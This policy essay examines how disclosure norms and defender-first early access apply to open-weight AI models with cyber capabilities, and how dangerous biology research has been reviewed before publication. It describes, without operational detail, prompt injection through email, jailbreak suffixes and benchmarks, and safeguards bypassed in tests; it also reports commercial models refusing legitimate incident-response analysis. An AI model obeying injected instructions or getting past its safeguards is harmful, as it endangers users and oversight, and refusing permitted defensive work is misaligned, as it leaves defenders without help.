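The US government is trying to speed up patching through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse it launched on 14 July 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, the executive order behind it calls for officials to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones they find, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches. The Treasury, the Defense Department, the NSA and CISA are among the agencies involved.

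If ten banks use AI to scan the same open-source program, its volunteer maintainers may receive the same report ten times. A clearinghouse could save them a lot of work by merging the reports and telling them which flaw to fix first. The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws, but it did not say how many flaws Gold Eagle had received or how many of them vendors had patched.

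Gold Eagle does not order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) also noted that the government had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The uncertainty about data protection is worrying because a central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, and EternalBlue came from the US government's own collection. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the official promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

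In 2017 English hospitals already had a patch and two warnings. Gold Eagle might have made those warnings clearer or more urgent, but, like NHS Digital, it could not have made the hospitals act on them. It is more likely to help with earlier steps, such as sorting reports and getting patches written.

### Flaws that a model finds in other software

Coordinated disclosure works when someone can write a fix, the people at risk want it, and enough of them install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Whether these conditions hold for open weights depends on which software or model contains the flaw.

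The condition can hold when a model finds a flaw in other software. If Kimi K3 finds a flaw in a mail server, the server's developers can patch it and administrators have strong reason to install the patch, so nobody has to recall K3. The patch also protects against any other model or human attacker that finds the same flaw.

The volume of such flaws is now a problem, because finding them is faster than fixing them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given them before similar models became widely available. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, despite its own deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The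 company now tries to send a patch or workaround with each report and to agree on a manageable pace with each project.

Flaws in the programs that run a model also pass the test. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious weight file could take over a computer through PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, even when the user had chosen the setting meant to prevent this. PyTorch's developers fixed the toolkit, and anyone who installed the new version was protected without having to change any model's weights.

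### Flaws in the model itself

A flaw in a model's weights is harder to fix than one in ordinary software. A programmer can often trace a software fault to a few lines and replace them, but a model's bad behaviour may depend on millions of weights. The developer has to train the model further, check that this has not damaged its other skills, and publish new weights. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version, such as a company with a Qwen-based product, then has to repeat that work on the new one, which takes much more effort than installing a Windows update.

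Whether people will do this depends on who the flaw harms. Suppose a model that handles a company's email obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages, and an attacker uses this to steal documents. The company wants a fix, and it can replace the model or limit the damage at once by requiring an employee to approve anything the model sends outside. This case partly passes the transfer test because honest users want the repair, but the repair may be slow and expensive, and the developer doesn't know who all the users are.

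A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A person who downloaded the model and wants those answers will keep the old version instead of switching to a fixed one. They may not need a jailbreak, since fine-tuning can remove the refusals altogether.

Jailbreaks still matter to a company that hosts an open model for the public, because it needs to stop its users from misusing the service. The company can add a filter while it waits for better weights. An embargo on a new jailbreak can therefore protect hosted services built on open models, but it does almost nothing to prevent misuse of private copies.

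Buytaert (2026) makes a similar argument about who should act in *Responsibility follows control*. Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for building websites, whose security team keeps reported flaws private until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade. For AI, Buytaert would put duties on whoever still has control. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release decisions, and companies that build products for what the model may access and do. This fits the email example well, but it offers little protection against someone who runs a private copy to do harm, because that person controls everything except the original release.

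### Reporting flaws in open models

AI researchers have borrowed parts of coordinated disclosure, but they have no standard deadline like CERT/CC's 45 days. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., July 2023) used open-weight models to calculate strings of odd-looking text that, when added to a harmful request, often overcame a model's refusals. Many of the strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. The researchers told the companies hosting those closed models before publishing, so the companies could block the strings they knew about. Advance notice could not protect the copies of open models that people had already downloaded.

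Some researchers now withhold more. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful or sensitive requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with eleven kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11 to 19 per cent. For three models with at most 31 billion parameters, the average rise was about 21 percentage points, but three models are too few to show that size was the cause.

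Maple and colleagues consulted companies and other interested parties before publishing. They released their results but share the exact prompts, templates and code only with approved auditors and researchers. In ordinary disclosure, the technical details eventually come out. Permanent secrecy makes more sense for open-weight models, because no patch will reach every copy. But the attacks came largely from published papers and practitioners' reports, so withholding the collection mainly means that attackers have to do more work to assemble their own. It also makes it harder for small developers to check their models.

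Longpre and colleagues proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), with standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a coordination centre to pass reports to every company that a flaw might affect. The centre would be particularly useful for open models, since someone who finds a flaw in Qwen is unlikely to know who has built on it. Project Zero's early notices would also help here, since developers could prepare to retrain derived models before learning the details of the attack.

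### Should AI copy security's norms?

Shevlane and Dafoe warned against copying these norms by default in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Security researchers had learned from long experience that publishing flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, and some AI researchers had adopted that conclusion. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the conclusion depends on facts about software that may not hold for AI research. It matters whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can turn it into a fix that reaches everyone who needs it.

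Software does unusually well on the last point because a vendor can send one patch to millions of computers. But many of the harms that worried AI researchers worked through people and institutions. If a model writes convincing lies, for example, no patch can protect the public from them.

Their argument has held up well for harms outside computer security. Someone who uses an open image model to make fake sexual pictures of a classmate is not exploiting a fault that anyone can patch. Websites can remove the pictures and the police can investigate, but publishing the model does little to help either. Against voice-cloning scams, banks can add checks and families can agree on a password, but these measures spread far more slowly than a Windows update.

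The old norms fit computer security best, because defenders can use the same model to find flaws and then patch them. Even there, publishing weights is quite different from publishing a flaw. An advisory concerns one fault in one program, and the researcher knows whom to warn. A capable model can find faults that nobody has listed, in programs its developer may never have heard of, so the developer has nobody in particular to notify. Defenders have to run the model on their own software to learn what needs patching, which is the main reason to give them access before public release.

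Attackers also need less skill than they did in 2020, when Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about research papers. Fasano and colleagues found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.3 in September and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Attackers who could not have used a research paper can use such a model. A hospital's small IT team can use it too, but the team has to test and install every important patch without interrupting care, while attackers need only one unpatched machine.

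## Giving defenders access before public release

A defender-first window is a period when selected defenders may use a model before its weights become public. For example, a company that supplies software to hospitals could run the model on its own code and fix the flaws it finds while attackers are still waiting for the release or looking for a substitute.

A defender-first window differs from three similar kinds of delay. An embargo covers one known software flaw, whereas nobody knows at the start of a defender-first window which flaws the model will find. In a staged release by size, the developer publishes small versions of a model before large ones, and attackers get each version on the same day as defenders. With permanent hosted access, the host never releases the weights and so keeps control of the model. A developer that sets a defender-first window gives up that control on the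 release date, so the wait is worthwhile mainly if defenders have fixed something by then.

### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion, to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the other versions in stages, ending with the largest in November. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts 264 days between the announcement and that final release. OpenAI spent the time studying misuse and ways to detect machine-written text, and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

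A model of that size became public despite the delay. In August, two recent graduates published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Defenders also had nothing to patch during the delay.

Later open releases came much faster. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, and DeepSeek did the same with R1. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before posting the weights but did not reserve the service for defenders, so they had no head start.

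### Restricted access in 2026

The best-documented attempt to give defenders early access is Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would get Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to offer to the public. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

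Anthropic used Glasswing to get defenders ready for when somebody else released a comparable model. It was not preparing to publish its own weights, so Glasswing is not quite a defender-first window. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

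Anthropic has since widened access while limiting what each user can do. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a business customer's code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot prompt Mythos 5 directly.

In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a test of 50 hacking tasks on another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for teams with the defensive level of access. They blocked none for teams authorised to simulate attacks, and the model completed 34 of them.

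OpenAI set up a similar system in May, according to CyberScoop. It offers GPT-5.5 for general work, the same model with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under tighter controls. In OpenAI's example, the ordinary model declines to write an attack on a known flaw and instead offers a program that checks for vulnerable versions, while the version for vetted defenders writes a demonstration attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of skill with software flaws, compared with 81.8 per cent for ordinary GPT-5.5. The scores are close, so the restriction depends heavily on the ordinary model's refusals, which would offer little protection if OpenAI published the model's weights.

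Defenders in all these programmes depend on the host, and some lost access when the June export order shut off Mythos 5. A host's filters can also block defensive work. In July, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commey recounts that the response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

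### What defenders did with the time

In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that Mozilla, one of Glasswing's recipients, had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Another recipient, Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical severity.

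By October, Anthropic said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. "Verified" means that somebody has confirmed the flaw, and the figure does not show how many flaws the partners repaired.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, with much weaker results. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). As far as it knew, the projects had patched 629 of them, or about 12 per cent. Many more flaws still had to be checked before Anthropic could report them.

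The May update helps explain the difference. Access to the best model mattered less than having staff who could change the code. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but several maintainers had so little time that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. At about the same time, businesses used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were mostly repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

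Outsiders have been more critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its data. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a narrower count than the 629 on the dashboard. It also reported that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service as not being security flaws, though reading them still took time.

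VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest are very dangerous. That may be right, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before anyone else found them, which is what early access is supposed to achieve.

### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Restricting an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get something comparable. Commey models three groups of potential users. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is free and easy to get. Defenders include many small organisations that lack the money or skills to find a substitute.

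In the model, defenders and sophisticated attackers under restriction each obtain an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, so their average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of a little over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, an average of about 17 months.

After a year of restriction, the chance of having a substitute is 1 − e<sup>−0.95</sup>, or 61 per cent, for a sophisticated attacker and 50 per cent for a defender. Both would certainly have had the model if the developer had published the weights at the start. On these numbers, restriction holds back defenders more, because it keeps the capability from 50 per cent of them and from 39 per cent of sophisticated attackers.

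That alone does not justify publishing. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so a release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's counterexamples, sophisticated attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps the attackers more because each gains five times as much from the model as a defender does.

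Commey then compares the total benefits and harms of four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about factors such as misuse, patching speed and the severity of irreversible losses.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best | Tends to win when |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Misuse is moderate and many independent defenders make good use of the model |
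| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% | Misuse is higher, but broad access is still valuable |
| Permanent controlled access | 18.3% | Misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find substitutes |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | There is very little opportunistic misuse |

Safeguards can be worth having even though a skilled user can remove them, because some casual users won't bother to do so. In the baseline, the safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse.

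Commey chose the ranges for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. They also vary with the width of the ranges. Permanent control is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3 per cent when they are wide. It is more reliable to conclude that each policy is best for some combinations, so showing that attackers have substitutes or that released weights are irrecoverable is not enough to settle the question.

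Some of the model's simplifications also matter in practice. In the model, a substitute is either adequate or useless, although an AI system might be good at finding flaws but poor at breaking into a network. The model also assumes that one group's success does not affect another's, which does not hold for a strong open release because attackers and defenders get the same substitute on the same day.

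### How likely defenders are to finish in time

An early-access window gives defenders a head start only if they deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying, λ the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. Commey uses the same symbols, except that λ has a subscript S.

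The chance that a defender finishes at about time t is proportional to μe<sup>−μt</sup>, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives the probability of success:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>).

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would beat the attackers' substitute if there were no release date. The term in brackets lowers that chance to account for the window ending. The table uses λ = 0.95 throughout.

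| Average time to deploy protection | Three-month window | Six-month window | No release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months (μ = 2.5, Commey's baseline) | 42% | 60% | 72% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 35% | 52% | 68% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 10% | 18% | 34% |

With μ at 2, defenders who get six months of early access succeed about half the time. Even if the developer never publishes the weights, attackers get a substitute first about a third of the time. Doubling a three-month window raises the chance of success from 35 to 52 per cent. Doubling the speed of deployment instead raises it to 57 per cent, without delaying release any further.

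Glasswing's open-source results suggest that μ can be very low. If the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard had been with maintainers for three months on average, and 12 per cent had been patched in that time, μ would be about 0.5, as in the bottom row. Three months is a guess, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but the dashboard leaves out the time users take to install them. Mozilla's rate was clearly much higher.

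The formula covers only defenders who receive the model and leaves out faulty patches and recipients who leak their access. In Commey's baseline, the best window is 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year maximum the analysis allows, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation. It would make more sense to tie the release to results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not otherwise install them.

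### How quickly open models catch up

Attackers get a substitute when somebody publishes one, if not sooner. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 estimate is that open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests behind this estimate and gives a longer lag, 6 to 10 months, for open models released between January and September 2025.

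AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, some simple enough for a technically minded beginner and others requiring an expert, and allowed five attempts at each. It then looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

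The institute also ran simulated attacks on a small company network. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. The headline range therefore describes only the best open model.

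AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and they had no active defenders. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The results also cover only cyber skills. GLM-5.2 was compared with models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made an unusually large jump, so the July figure could not show how long open developers would need to match that jump.

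In an early test of pre-release access, UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot posted the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In the multi-step attack test "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary because the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run.

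The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason K3 was weaker at hacking than at general work. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If Moonshot did this, Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of the answers it could copy. Filters on a hosted model would then slow the spread of a dangerous skill to other models as well as stop individual users.

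Any such delay was short. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 appeared in June, and Moonshot posted its model's weights about five months later, in November. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates a slightly longer gap using GLM-5.3 and an index of cyber tests.

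If K3.1 Pro also matches the older Mythos Preview, as seems likely, Glasswing's first partners had just under seven months before comparable open weights appeared, and the organisations that joined in June had about five. Closed models have since improved. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. If open models' lag holds, they will be able to do the same by about mid-2027 at the latest.

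These measurements make Commey's baseline look optimistic. If attackers wait an average of 4 to 7 months for a substitute, λ is between 1.7 and 3. Defenders with μ at 2 and a six-month window then succeed 37 to 45 per cent of the time, rather than the baseline 52 per cent. But Commey warns that the lag between release dates is not the same as the time an attacker needs. A spy agency might steal a model before its release, and a small gang might lack the machines to run K3.1 Pro even after its release.

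The constant rate also means that attackers who don't yet have a substitute are as likely to get one in the first week as in any later week. If an open substitute instead arrived exactly four months into the window, 49 per cent of defenders would finish in time, compared with 37 per cent when four months is the average. A fairly regular lag therefore helps defenders, who can plan around it.

### What would a patch be in biology?

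The practice of giving defenders early access transfers to open-weight models in computer security when the recipients can write patches and get users to install them. The developer still controls the weights during the early-access period, so it does not need to retrieve any copies. Even if a competitor cuts that period short, defenders keep the fixes they have already made.

Biological misuse is much harder to prepare for in this way. If a model could help somebody make a virus more dangerous, biologists with early access could find out what the model can do, but no software patch would protect people from the virus. A vaccine comes closest, but its makers would have to guess which virus to target, and it would need clinical trials, factories and people willing to take it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which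 was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. If protection takes two years on average, a six-month window would succeed 18 per cent of the time, using the earlier numbers.

Screening DNA orders is more like a software patch. Many companies that make DNA check each order against known dangerous sequences, and one update to their software can cover orders from all their customers. In 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, although the updated programs still missed some. Screening companies with early access to a new biological model could use it to look for such gaps. But some suppliers do not screen, and a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine may not need to order DNA.

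Better ventilation, stockpiled masks and regular sewage testing would help against many diseases, including ones nobody has predicted. They take years to put in place, though, and governments can start on them without access to any model.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous skills out of the weights. In October, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it. If a developer can neither reliably remove the skill nor wait for a patch, a six-month window mostly postpones the danger. In that case, if release depended on working defences, as Commey suggests for software, the developer could have to host a biological model for years before releasing its weights.

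## Reviewing dangerous biology research before publication

Biologists have tried to control dangerous results before publication, because a published result cannot be patched like software. Reviewers can ask for changes to a paper, or stop an experiment before it produces a result. The best-documented attempts are American, partly because the US government pays for so much of the research.

### What makes information dangerous

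In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to the risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details. News that an experiment worked can be an idea hazard, because other people learn from it that the attempt is worth making. Redaction, or cutting sensitive details before publication, can keep dangerous data from spreading but does little to contain a dangerous idea.

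The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, uses the narrower term "dual-use research of concern" for research that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment. Without the word "directly", the definition would cover most of microbiology. According to NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing*, the board listed seven types of such research in June 2007, including work that helps a pathogen get past the human immune system.

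Whether an experiment is acceptable also depends on the circumstances. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics, pointed out in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that the same experiment may be acceptable in a secure laboratory in Rotterdam but extremely worrying in wartime Damascus.

### The bird flu papers

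H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had caught it from poultry. Health officials wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between people.

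In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had separately done much the same with a hybrid virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

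The advisory board reviewed both papers and in December unanimously advised the journals to publish them without the details needed to repeat the work. Selected scientists would get the full versions. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission. The board could only advise. Classifying the experiments as secret would have barred publication, but the government had not done so.

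*Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to redact, provided the government set up a way to get the missing details to people who needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers also announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted a year.

The plan for selective sharing failed. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, most of the experts at a WHO meeting in February thought it unworkable, and the meeting recommended full publication. Somebody would have had to decide which flu researchers qualified, and those researchers would have had to keep the details secret.

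The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, unpublished data and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the work in the near term, because neither altered virus seemed both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details might help officials look for dangerous mutations in wild birds, and worried that American redaction would damage international cooperation on flu.

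The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's virus might be as dangerous as its natural parent and that his paper could enable misuse immediately. They also doubted the promised benefits, since existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading flu before it got out.

The reversal was partly a response to new findings by Fouchier's group that its virus spread less easily than seasonal flu and made ferrets less ill. The board had also lost its preferred compromise because, without a system for controlled access, redaction would have kept the details from health officials in countries with bird flu as well as from terrorists. The board still called for such a system in its March report. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

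### A Dutch licence to publish

The Dutch government had not expected the dispute. According to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), it saw an export licence as its only tool. EU export rules cover technology for certain dangerous pathogens, and Fouchier wanted to send his paper to an American journal. The Dutch trade minister, Henk Bleker, thought the government could block publication by refusing a licence. Fouchier risked up to six years in prison if he published without one.

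He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later, according to Charatsis in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. He and the Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to argue that he had never needed it.

Fouchier relied on the two exemptions in EU law for basic research and for information in the public domain. He argued that his group wanted to understand how flu viruses come to spread through the air, and that it had used only published methods. But the basic research exemption does not cover research aimed mainly at a practical goal, and, as van der Bruggen observed, Fouchier had said on other occasions that the work was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

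A court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. It held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received his licence without conditions and so had nothing to gain from it. The appeals court did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government could require a licence to publish it. Van der Bruggen thought researchers in the same position would still have to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected should sue before applying.

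He also noted that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though people abroad could read it online within minutes. A European developer that uploads weights to a server in Amsterdam could likewise argue that it needs no licence. General-purpose models are not on the EU's control list, so this would matter only for something like a specialised model containing unpublished know-how about a listed pathogen.

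### Botulinum and horsepox

Redaction was more likely to work for two 2013 papers on botulinum toxin. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, had found what looked like a new type of the toxin in a sample from a sick baby, and existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, which the researchers meant to withhold until a treatment existed.

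This was close to an ideal case for redaction. Doctors learned that the toxin existed, and only one piece of data was missing, which readers could not work out from the rest. But withholding it made the finding hard to check. After other laboratories obtained the bacterium, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published its draft genome in 2014. Government researchers then showed that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The redaction did little harm and gained some time, but wider sharing might have revealed sooner that it was unnecessary.

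In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had made horsepox virus from DNA they ordered from a company. Horsepox is not known to be a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which the WHO declared eradicated in 1980. Critics feared the work would show others that they could recreate smallpox.

Redaction could have done little about that fear, because the main hazard was the idea, which was already public. Evans had described the work at a WHO meeting in 2016, and the press had reported it in 2017. American funding rules did not apply, because the laboratory was in Canada and the money came from Tonix, a private drug company. *PLOS ONE*'s dual-use research committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Other journals had already rejected the paper, though not necessarily for security reasons.

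Authors can submit a rejected paper to other journals until one accepts it. Suppose five journals independently review a paper that nobody should publish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 per cent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about the risk. Developers of equally capable models, and the countries they work in, are in the same position.

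### Moving the decision to the start

The board concluded from the flu dispute that reviewers should look for dual-use problems early in a project, and certainly before anyone writes a manuscript. The US government issued a policy based on that principle in March 2012, on the day the board met. Later rules moved the review even earlier, towards the time when a researcher applies for funding.

| US rule | What it covered | Who had to act |
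|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Federally funded work of seven types on 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Funding agencies, for current and proposed projects |
| 2014 policy | The same list | Universities and other institutions, through their own review committees |
| 2017 guidance | Work expected to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | A panel at the health department, before funding |
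| 2024 policy | A longer list of pathogens, plus a separate category for pandemic risks | Researchers and institutions first; federal officials for the riskiest work |
| 2026 policy | Dangerous changes to any biological agent | Researchers, institutions and a single national board, before funding |

In October 2014 the government also paused new funding for some gain-of-function work (experiments that give an organism new properties) on flu and two related groups of coronaviruses. Several accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including a shipment of live anthrax, had shifted the debate from terrorism to laboratory safety. The pause ended in December 2017, once the new health department panel was in place.

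Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) describe the 2024 policy as introduced and then quickly rescinded. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and told officials to write a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement was more than ten months late.

### The rules in late 2026

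The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen easier to spread or reviving an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. The policy counts an information hazard as a possible harm, so the knowledge an experiment produces can count as harmful even if the organism never leaves the laboratory.

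Before applying for funding, researchers must state in writing whether their project falls, or might fall, under the ban. If it might, a committee at their institution helps them weigh the risks and benefits. A single independent board then checks whether the project stays outside the ban, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers said the ban didn't apply. If a permitted experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result, the researchers must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

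The policy contains little about publication. Journals "could consider" closer review, and researchers must describe their precautions if a journal asks.

Much of this review system was unfinished when the policy came out. Counting from the policy's date, the board was due by 18 October and the main guidance for institutions by 17 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects that officials flagged in 2025 on hold until both exist and NIH has set its own requirements. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that this affects about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Critics note that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

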